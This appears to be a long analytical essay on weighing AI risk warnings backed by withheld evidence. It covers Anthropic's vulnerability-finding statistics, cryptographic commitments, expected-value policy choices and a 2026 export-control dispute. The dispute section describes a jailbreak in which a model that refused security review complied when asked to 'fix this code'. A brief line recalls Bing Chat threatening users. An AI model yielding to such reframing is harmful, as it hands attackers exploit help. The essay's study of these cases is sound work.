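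An early search of public records didn't help much either. VulnCheck, a security company, searched the main public register of software flaws and found only one entry explicitly attributed to Glasswing. Nearly all the flaws were still unpatched and secret, so the register would have looked almost the same whether Anthropic's claim was true or false. Some readers nonetheless took the low count as evidence that Anthropic was exaggerating.

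### What the percentages measure

Anthropic also published statistics about the flaws it could not describe. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202.

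| Figure | Out of what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 89% (April) | 198 reports that contractors reviewed | The contractor chose exactly the same severity as the model |
| 90.6% (May) | 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical | The flaw was real |
| 62.4% (May) | The same 1,752 findings | The flaw was real, and reviewers also rated it high or critical |

More than a third of the alarms that the model rated as serious were either false or less serious than rated. A reader who saw only the 90.6% might wrongly think that nine out of ten of the model's alarms were serious.

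The April and May figures are also hard to reconcile. If reviewers had agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings on the 1,587 real flaws, at least 1,412 would have stayed high or critical, which is 81% of the 1,752 rather than 62.4%. The 198 reports were probably easier or better chosen than the later ones, and applying the April figure to all the findings would have overestimated how many would stay high or critical.

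The figures then seemed to improve. On its disclosure dashboard for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that of 1,430 findings the model had rated high or critical, the outside firms had also rated 1,373 (96%) high or critical. But this comparison covers only findings on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists flaws the company has reported or plans to report. Because Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, findings that a firm had downgraded were probably less likely to reach the ledger.

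The people who maintain the software rated the flaws as less severe than the model did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that, of the flaws both had rated, the model called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic explains such gaps by saying that maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model does not know. That is plausible, but the maintainers also know best how people use their software.

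These percentages describe only the findings that someone has checked. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer pointed out that the 90.6% covers only 1,752 of the 23,019 findings. It would apply to the rest only if the reviewed findings were typical, but Anthropic sent the most serious ones to reviewers first. Anthropic also counts a flaw as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. It recommends the number of repairs as a more reliable but slow measure. By November it knew of 629 repairs among 5,087 reported flaws.

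### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The best outside support came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Fortune (2026) reports that Mozilla used a preview of the model to identify and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. According to Anthropic, this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Anthropic's previous model. Mozilla could test every report against its own code, and its account is somewhat more credible because announcing 271 flaws in its own browser risked embarrassment. But outsiders can't tell from the number how many of the flaws were serious, or whether another model would have found them with the same effort.

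The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined what the model could do, not how many flaws it had found. OODA Loop quotes its finding that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days. Anthropic adds that no earlier model had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks. The institute directed the model to attack and gave it network access, so the tests show what it can do with that much help. They are good evidence that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but they barely support the claim that it found "thousands" of flaws.

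Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. Independent researchers had found that when similar models catch nearly every real flaw, they also report plausible flaws in correct code. The May figures gave the false-alarm rate for the findings that reviewers had checked, but not for the unfiltered output.

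Schneier and Lie also reported that a security company, Aisle, had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples using smaller, cheaper, public models. This counts against the claim that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but not against the claim that the flaws were real, since Aisle's models found them too. How much it weakens the claim about Mythos Preview depends on what Aisle gave its models. If Aisle showed them the faulty piece of code, they had an easier task than searching a whole program for an unknown flaw.

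By June Schneier was harsher, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier could not know this without the data he was complaining about. Drake was right, because a critic can fairly call a claim unproven when its evidence is kept secret, but needs evidence of their own to call it false.

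A single maintainer's experience can mislead too. Garrity reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. If the 90.6% rate applied to curl, the chance of three or more false alarms in five would be less than 1%. But Anthropic had sent reports to hundreds of projects, so a few maintainers were likely to get a bad batch, and those maintainers have the most interesting stories.

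Outsiders can now test the model's ability more directly. In an October note on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says that qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including a successor called Mythos 5.1.

### Whether Anthropic opened its commitments on time

For any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, the 135-day limit ran out by 20 August. On 17 July the April article still showed 15 bare hashes, which the promise allowed. It is unclear whether Anthropic had opened them all by 20 August. Anthropic had not said when it reported each flaw, so an outsider could not tell when a given hash was overdue. Listing a calendar deadline beside each hash would have solved this.

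Anthropic did better with its ledger, which launched on 22 May and had 7,349 entries by November. Each entry begins as a bare hash. When the period for repairs ends, Anthropic publishes the details, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to recompute the hash from the published file. The file contains a long technical description that nobody could guess word for word, though it doesn't seem to include a separate random string. The ledger uses a longer version of SHA-3 and a different kind of document, so a file published there cannot be used to check an April hash, even for the same flaw.

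The early record on timing was poor. On 9 June Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten flaws that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being opened, and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. By 24 July the ten had also passed the longer limit of 135 days, but Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August. This does not prove that Anthropic broke a promise, because its policy allowed extensions and exceptions, but for three months no one could tell from the ledger whether Anthropic was keeping its promises.

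Outsiders also cannot reconstruct the timing from the ledger's own dates. Garrity found that the date given for opening a finding was not the day it appeared. Anthropic also states that its "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. The hash therefore proves only that the document existed by the day outsiders could first see the hash. Anyone who wants to rely on the ledger needs an independent, dated copy. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, did something similar for the totals by sending the dashboard's count of 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects to a public mailing list the day after the launch. Anthropic cannot edit that message.

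Withdrawn entries are another weakness. By about September, Garrity had found 245 of them, more than the 202 marked as fixed, which made him doubt Anthropic's figures for real flaws. His doubt is understandable, but Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and seals a new version, or when a flaw was already known. An entry withdrawn before opening shows only its hash and date, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic was correcting a spelling or retracting a false alarm. Anthropic could publish how many entries it withdrew for each reason. It has been open about some other corrections. In November, it explained that three of its totals had fallen mainly because many reported findings were duplicates.

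Future commitments should open sooner, because Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new targets for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The company aims to publish details of high-severity and critical flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45 days, or when a fix is released if that is earlier, with several exceptions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

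A zero-knowledge proof convinces the recipient straight away without the holder ever having to reveal the evidence, whereas with a hash commitment the recipient has to wait until the holder reveals it.

A common illustration uses a colour-blind man with two balls that look identical to him. His friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is sure that the balls differ, but still does not know which one is red.

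Arms inspectors have a more serious version of this problem. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors must check that the objects it presents are real warheads, but the country will not let them see the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature*. The country fires neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors, which each count the neutrons that reach them. Normally the counts would form an image of the warhead, something like an X-ray.

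To hide the picture, the country secretly gives each detector a starting count before the test. At a spot where it expects 3,000 neutrons to get through, it might start the detector at 2,000. Where it expects 1,000, it would start at 4,000. If the warhead is genuine, every detector finishes at about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank image. The final counts vary randomly by about 70 either way, and the country adds random variation to the starting counts so that this noise doesn't reveal the design either. If a fake is missing metal at the first spot, 3,600 neutrons might get through, and that detector would finish at 5,600, far outside the normal variation.

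A dishonest country could choose starting counts that suit the fake, so it has to prepare two sets of detectors that are supposed to be identical. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the object under test and which goes behind a warhead already accepted as genuine. Starting counts that suit the fake would spoil the blank image behind the genuine warhead. If the country has doctored one set, it has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round. After ten rounds, the chance is less than one in 1,000.

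The method shows only that two objects match, so the inspector still needs a reason to believe that the reference warhead is genuine. One option is to take it from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm those with fakes. Glaser and his colleagues tested their scheme in computer simulations, not on a real warhead.

A claim about risk can be proved this way if a mechanical test can settle it. The water-plant team could seal its 40 transcripts with a hash, publish its scoring script, and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the script counts 12 successes in the sealed files. The operator would know that the team had counted honestly, without seeing any of the commands. But the proof would not show that the replica resembles a real plant, that the script measures the right thing, or that the transcripts are genuine.

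Software flaws often suit the method better. A computer can check the statement "we know an input that makes this program misbehave in this way", and anyone can obtain the program. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues built proofs of such statements for real flaws, including Heartbleed, a notorious vulnerability in a widely used encryption library. Anthropic could perhaps have proved some of its April claims this way, but it would have had to name each program, and it was withholding even the names. Proving something about a large program or AI model also takes far more computing than running it.

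No such proof could establish the severity ratings, because they depend on human judgement about how people use the software. Claims such as "this attack would poison a town" and "criminals will try it this year" also depend on human judgement, so no such proof could establish them either.

### Dated predictions

A prediction needs no cryptography if the holder can state it publicly. The water-plant team could publish, "Within 90 days, the manufacturer will issue an urgent repair for the remote connection on one of its controllers." It should add a probability and define "urgent repair" so that nobody can dispute the result later. If naming the remote connection would help an attacker, the team can publish a hash of the prediction instead.

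A good prediction is one that would probably fail if the danger were not real. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 70% chance of such a repair if the danger is real and a 5% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 14, so if the repair appears, the operator's estimate should rise from the 27% it reached after the careful team's warning:

18/49 × 14 = 252/49, a probability of 84%

If the 90 days pass without a repair, the estimate should fall to about 10%. A prediction that "software companies will issue security repairs this year" would not change the estimate, since it would come true in either case.

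A forecast's date is as important as the event it predicts. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that if their early results held, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones, but they gave no date. By November, outside firms had rated 189 of the findings on the ledger as critical, according to Anthropic's table. This is well short of a thousand, but most candidates were still waiting for review, and the ledger covers only open-source software. The forecast has neither failed nor come true, and without a date it may never fail. Anthropic's promise to report publicly on Glasswing within 90 days was much easier to judge, and the company published its update after 45 days.

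The main drawback of a prediction is the delay. The operator needs to decide this week whether to disconnect its controllers, and a result in 90 days can only help it decide whether to keep them disconnected. A prediction is also more useful if it is about something that precautions won't affect, such as what the manufacturer will find when it examines the controller.

### Letting an outsider choose the sample

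A holder that cannot show all its evidence can let an outsider choose a small part of it at random. The outsider reads only that part, in confidence, and reports what share of it was sound. The holder reveals very little and cannot steer the outsider towards its best examples.

The holder first publishes a numbered list of hashes, one for each item. The two sides then choose which items to check using a number that neither can predict, such as the result of next week's lottery. The holder shows the outsider those items, and the outsider checks them against the hashes. The order matters because a holder who knew which numbers would be chosen before publishing the list could put favorable items in those places.

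Random sampling could answer the question that Schneier and Lie asked about Mythos Preview. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and found 94.2% of those to be real, but Anthropic had chosen which ones to send. If an outsider drew 400 at random from all the candidates, the share of real flaws in the sample would usually be within about five percentage points of the true share. Reviewing the sample would take less than a tenth of the work already done, and the public would learn more about the whole collection from it than from the 6,376. An organisation such as METR could draw the sample and pay the reviewers.

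In the water-plant case, suppose the operator's engineer reads 5 transcripts, chosen at random from the 12 the team counts as successes. If 6 of the 12 are not successes, she has less than a 1% chance of missing them all. If only 2 are not, she has a 32% chance of missing both.

She cannot draw the four failed replicas if the team left them off its list, so she should compare the list with something the team would find hard to change, such as the computing bills for the tests. Running five replicas would have cost about five times as much as running one.

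## Choosing action that fits the evidence

Even after all these checks, nobody outside the company will be certain that the danger is real, but someone still has to decide what to do. Suppose an official has heard the same warning as the plant operator and believes it to the same degree. The official can order the company to delay its AI model briefly or to withdraw it. A 27% chance that criminals could poison a town's water is a good reason to order a brief delay but, on the figures below, a poor reason to order a withdrawal.

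### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution prevents harm only if the danger is real, but it costs the same either way. On average it is worth taking when

probability of the risk × harm prevented > cost

To compare harm with cost, the official has to put both in the same units. Call the full harm of an attack 100 units. A short delay costs 1 unit and would prevent 30, because some plants would use the time to disconnect their controllers. A withdrawal costs 30 units and would prevent 90. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the delay is better than doing nothing when

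30*p* > 1, so *p* > 3.3%

Withdrawal is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 33%. But the official could choose the delay instead, so withdrawal also has to beat the delay:

90*p* − 30 > 30*p* − 1, so *p* > 48%

An official who considered only withdrawal and inaction would therefore overreact whenever the probability was between 33% and 48%. The table shows each order's average net benefit at three degrees of belief from earlier in the case.

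| Belief that the danger is real | Delay | Withdrawal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, after the jumpy team's warning | +0.2 | −26.4 | Delay, barely |
| 27%, after the careful team's warning | +7.1 | −5.7 | Delay |
| 75%, after an independent engineer confirms it | +21.5 | +37.5 | Withdrawal |

The careful team's warning is probably wrong, but the delay is still clearly worth ordering. With a 27% chance that the warning is right, the delay would be worthwhile even if it cost eight times as much. With a 4% chance, it would be worthwhile at a cost of 1 unit but not at 2.

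The official can misjudge the size of the harm and the drawbacks of a precaution at least as easily as the probability. If hospitals or security engineers depend on a model, withdrawing it also does harm, and the official has to count that among the drawbacks. A precaution may also prevent much less harm than people fear. If criminals could carry out the same attack with a different model, withdrawing this one would prevent very little, however terrible the attack.

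The official doesn't need an exact probability, because the delay is the best choice at any probability between 3.3% and 48%. Two advisers who put the danger at 10% and 40% can agree on the delay without resolving their disagreement about the probability.

### What a review is worth

The official can also pay for better evidence before choosing. One way is to hire the independent engineer, who confirms 80% of real dangers and 10% of unreal ones. At odds of 18 to 49, or 27%, the chance that she confirms this danger is

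18/67 × 0.8 + 49/67 × 0.1 = 28.8%

If she does not confirm it, the official's belief falls to 8% and the official orders the delay, as would have happened without her, so the review gains nothing. If she confirms it, the belief rises to 75% and the official withdraws the model instead of delaying it, which is better by about 15.8 units. The chance that she confirms it is 28.8%, so the review is worth about 4.5 units on average, minus her fee and any harm that happens while she reads.

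The same review is worth only about 0.6 units to an official who starts at 4%, because at most it can prevent an unnecessary delay. A review by a second such engineer is worth about 2 units to an official who starts at 75%. If the company chose what the first engineer read, her confirmation would raise the official's belief only to 33%. Her review would then be worth nothing, because the official would order the delay whatever she said.

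### Cheap steps first

The delay also gives the engineer time to read the transcripts. The official should look first for steps like this, which are cheap, easy to undo and temporary, and which bring better evidence. Holding the model back for a month while the manufacturer examines its controller meets all of these conditions. Making every plant replace its controllers would be expensive, hard to undo and open-ended, and would bring no better evidence beyond what the engineers might learn while doing the work.

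The order should include an end date. An official who lifts a restriction will be blamed if an attack follows, but is unlikely to be blamed for leaving it in place, so restrictions without an end date tend to last. A delay that loses 1 unit does little harm once, but after thirty renewals the total loss is greater than the loss from the withdrawal. Each renewal should depend on new evidence, or on a good reason why the expected evidence is late.

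The official and the company should also agree at the start which findings will lead to which action, because neither side yet knows which standard will suit it. They could agree that the company will withdraw the model if the engineer confirms the danger, that the delay will end at once if the manufacturer shows that real controllers reject the model's commands, and that the delay will otherwise expire on schedule. People who disagree about how likely a finding is can still agree on what to do if it appears. No list will cover everything, so the official needs the power to depart from it, with written reasons.

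OpenAI acted on an unresolved finding of this kind in August 2026. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, require stricter safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, the highest of which is "Critical". On 7 August the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in hacking. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The company could have relaxed those controls if later tests had been reassuring. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, which restricts the dangerous ability without withholding the rest of the model.

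That sequence doesn't prove to outsiders that the August precaution was right, because OpenAI made both judgements itself. The phrase "cannot rule out" also gives no probability. Few dangers can be ruled out completely, so the phrase can support a precaution with few drawbacks but is not enough to justify one with serious drawbacks.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government took much more drastic action on evidence that it did not show. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted organisations, but has safeguards intended to block hacking requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied wherever the person lived and covered Anthropic's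 own foreign employees.

The order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A script described in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) recorded one user losing access to Fable at 9.59 pm.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Journalists who saw the letter support the first complaint. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and imposed them "until further notice". He did name the outcome he feared, which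 a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), describes as use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had published three opinions saying that remote access to software was not an export. Anthropic knew what the government feared and which laws it was using, but not why the government thought the danger was real.

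### The Amazon report

The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Then, on 11 June, during a call about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

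Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and could expect to lose by damaging it, so it probably did not invent the warning. But it could have misjudged how serious the finding was.

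Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several steps. Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work and no reason for an export control.

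People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave Axios a less reassuring description of the result for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They said the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw. The two descriptions may refer to the same scripts, because testing a repair usually involves trying to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration that had identified a few minor, previously known flaws. But on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it acknowledged that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. That was probably the detail most likely to worry an official, and Anthropic should have mentioned it at the start.

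### What the order could prevent

Both sides agreed that the jailbreak worked, so the argument was mostly about how much harm a suspension would prevent. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the one demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used any of the others, and the suspension prevented almost none of the harm that Amazon had demonstrated.

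Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and outsiders could not repeat the tests exactly without Amazon's paper. Nearly 150 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they described the Mythos models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's paper, so their signatures are weak evidence about its contents. The signatures are better evidence about what other models can do, because security professionals were already using those models for such work.

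One reasonable objection to Anthropic's tests is that they measured what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable, not the most that a determined attacker could obtain. The same safeguards also restricted access to much stronger hacking abilities, and one successful bypass makes it more likely that others exist. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but admitted that somebody would probably find one eventually.

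The government's explanations were brief and came mostly from unnamed officials. One said they had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Another told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted reluctantly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

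Officials may have had other evidence. Nolan mentions a report that they suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak, though the basis for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Herrera and Nolan cite another report that the agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He would not say whether Jassy had called. He said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. When a member asked about his bureau's own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre.

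Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked the department for the evidence. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what standard of evidence it had applied, who had carried out the technical tests, whether other models had the same ability, and what would lead it to lift the order. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, so the department could have explained itself to them without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

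### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. This was sensible even though Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, because the government knew who would use it. He could have exempted those organisations on the first day. On 30 June he withdrew the rest of the order, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. The company says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. That side effect supports Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders.

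The new safeguard may not have hindered attackers much. When it blocks a request, Fable passes the request to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Either Amazon's finding was never very dangerous or the repair dealt with only a small part of the danger. The lifting of the restrictions also makes it somewhat less likely that the government had strong evidence of foreign spies using Fable, since blocking one technique would hardly have addressed that threat, though this is a guess. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the centre that Kessler cited to defend the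 order thought highly of the safeguards that the government found inadequate.

No court decided whether the order was lawful. A legal technology company with staff in Canada had sued, but it dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the danger. A pause of a few days would have been far less disruptive, and each side blames the other for the lack of one. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. Amodei reportedly asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw anything. The government could have asked for a three-day pause and given Anthropic's security-cleared staff its findings in writing. Anthropic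 could have offered the same pause in exchange for the findings. The government might still have secret evidence that justifies the full suspension, but it has given outsiders little reason to assume so.

Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds to what existing tools provide, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can learn the technique. Amazon's jailbreak would probably score low on the first and high on the last, since newspapers printed the three words. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about in June. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft does not specify a score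 at which a company should suspend a model, and the companies and the government would need to agree on one before the next case.

### Enormous harms and tiny probabilities

Multiplying probability by harm has the well-known weakness that a very improbable claim can justify action if the claimed harm is large enough. Suppose a caller tells the official that the AI model will kill everyone on Earth unless the company withdraws it. If the official counts that as 10 billion units of harm, a probability of one in a hundred million still gives an expected harm of 100 units, well above the 30 units that a withdrawal would cause. If this is not enough, the caller can claim a larger harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. Nick Bostrom later retold it as a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet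 by promising an enormous reward.

One reply is that the official should assign a lower probability to a warning as the claimed harm grows. A caller with no evidence can say "a billion deaths" as easily as "a thousand", so the larger number does not make the warning more believable, and larger disasters are usually less likely. If the official divides the probability by ten whenever the claimed harm grows tenfold, the expected harm stays the same. This is a sensible habit, but nobody has proved that probabilities must fall that fast, so it does not solve the philosophical puzzle.

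At such low probabilities, the official also can't tell which action is safer. Withdrawing the model might itself lead to a catastrophe, perhaps because a defender would have used it to find a fatal flaw in time. Without evidence that catastrophe is more likely with the model or without it, these possibilities give the official no reason to prefer keeping it or withdrawing it.

Some people would ignore any probability below a fixed level, such as one in a million. This rule would let them refuse the mugger, but it is crude, because someone who ignores a million independent one-in-a-million risks has a 63% chance of suffering at least one.

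None of this is a reason to ignore the water-plant warning, because the 27% comes from the team's record of true and false warnings, not from the size of the harm. The official's estimate of the harm should also be based on evidence. Transcripts of attacks on a replica water plant are evidence of a danger to towns, but a caller who uses them to predict the end of humanity needs further evidence.

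### Waiting for public evidence

Others argue that governments should wait until the evidence is public and firm. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, took a similar view in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. This argument is serious because a government that acts on secret evidence can be wrong for a long time before anyone can correct it, as happened over Iraq.

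*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a very high standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the faults but never published a report on what caused them. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings. The paper therefore proposes that regulation begin by making risks easier to identify and study, and it lists fifteen ways to do so.

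Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is fair as a warning about motives, but it does not help much with secret evidence. By 1965 strong published evidence already showed that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was refusing to accept it. An official who hears a secret warning has seen no evidence. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to companies, which is a reason to read the researchers' article carefully but does not refute it.

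The two sides disagree less than their slogans make it seem. In the water-plant example, withdrawal is a major commitment and needs a probability above 48%, while a short delay needs only 3.3%. Someone can therefore consistently demand strong evidence for withdrawal and accept weak evidence for a short delay. The seventeen researchers also called for testing, incident reports and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the researchers did not say what regulators should do about these.

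A more radical objection is that nobody can estimate such probabilities. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of danger from artificial general intelligence, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. That may be right about a technology nobody has built, but it is less convincing for a controller that a manufacturer can examine next week and a team whose earlier warnings somebody has counted.

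Waiting is also a choice, and at 27% an official who waits instead of ordering the delay loses 7.1 units on average. The loss is smaller if the official can easily reverse the release later. Anthropic could switch Fable off within five hours because the model ran on computers that the company or its partners controlled. If a company publishes a model's weights, other people can keep copies, and no later order can recall them all.

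When evidence is restricted, waiting for it to become public may not help the person who must decide. The water-plant team will publish its transcripts only after the manufacturer has repaired the controllers, when the official no longer needs them. Public evidence could arrive sooner only if someone else discovered or exploited the flaw.

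## What to do when decision-makers do not act

Suppose the water-plant team asks the chief executive to delay the model for a month, and the chief executive refuses. The refusal may be reasonable. The manufacturer may have promised a repair for next week, or the chief executive may have learned that most plants have a mechanical valve that limits the chlorine. A confidentiality agreement may forbid the chief executive from mentioning either fact. The team, like the operator, then has to judge a claim without seeing the evidence.

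A refusal by someone who has considered the warning is evidence against the danger. Suppose an attentive chief executive, with sources of information the team lacks, would refuse in 30% of cases where the danger is real and in 80% of cases where it is not. The team had put the danger at 47%, or odds of 8 to 9, and should now lower its estimate:

8/9 × 0.3/0.8 = 1/3, a probability of 25%

If the chief executive refuses every request that would delay a sale, the refusal is not evidence, and the estimate should stay at 47%.

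The disagreement may also be about how much harm a delay would do. The official in the earlier example thought a short delay would do 1 unit of harm and prevent 30 if the model was dangerous. If hospitals are waiting for the model and the delay would do 10 units of harm, it is worthwhile only when the probability of danger is above 33%. The team, which puts that probability at 47%, would still want the delay, but someone who had heard only the warning and put it at 27% could sensibly refuse.

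### Telling a reasonable refusal from neglect

The team can ask the chief executive some questions:

- What did the tests find? Someone who cannot say roughly what the model did, and how often, has not considered the warning.
- Which part of the team's argument is wrong? The objection could be to the probability, the harm, the cost of a delay, or the idea that a delay would help.
- What finding would change the decision, and is anyone looking for it?
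- Does the decision depend on something the team may not see? If so, could a person whom both sides trust look at it and say whether it answers the warning?
- Would the decision be the same if the release were six months away?
- When will somebody reconsider it?

The answers don't have to persuade the team. A chief executive who can explain the refusal and has set a date for reconsidering it may be wrong, but is not neglecting the danger. If the only answer is that the matter is closed, the team has good reason to go further. The team should also decide beforehand which answers would satisfy it, because it is not asking in good faith if it would reject every answer.

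### The lawful steps, in order

The team should start with private, easy steps, partly because they may show that the team is mistaken. It should skip these steps if people could die while it waits. California's law does not require employees to complain internally before they go to the authorities.

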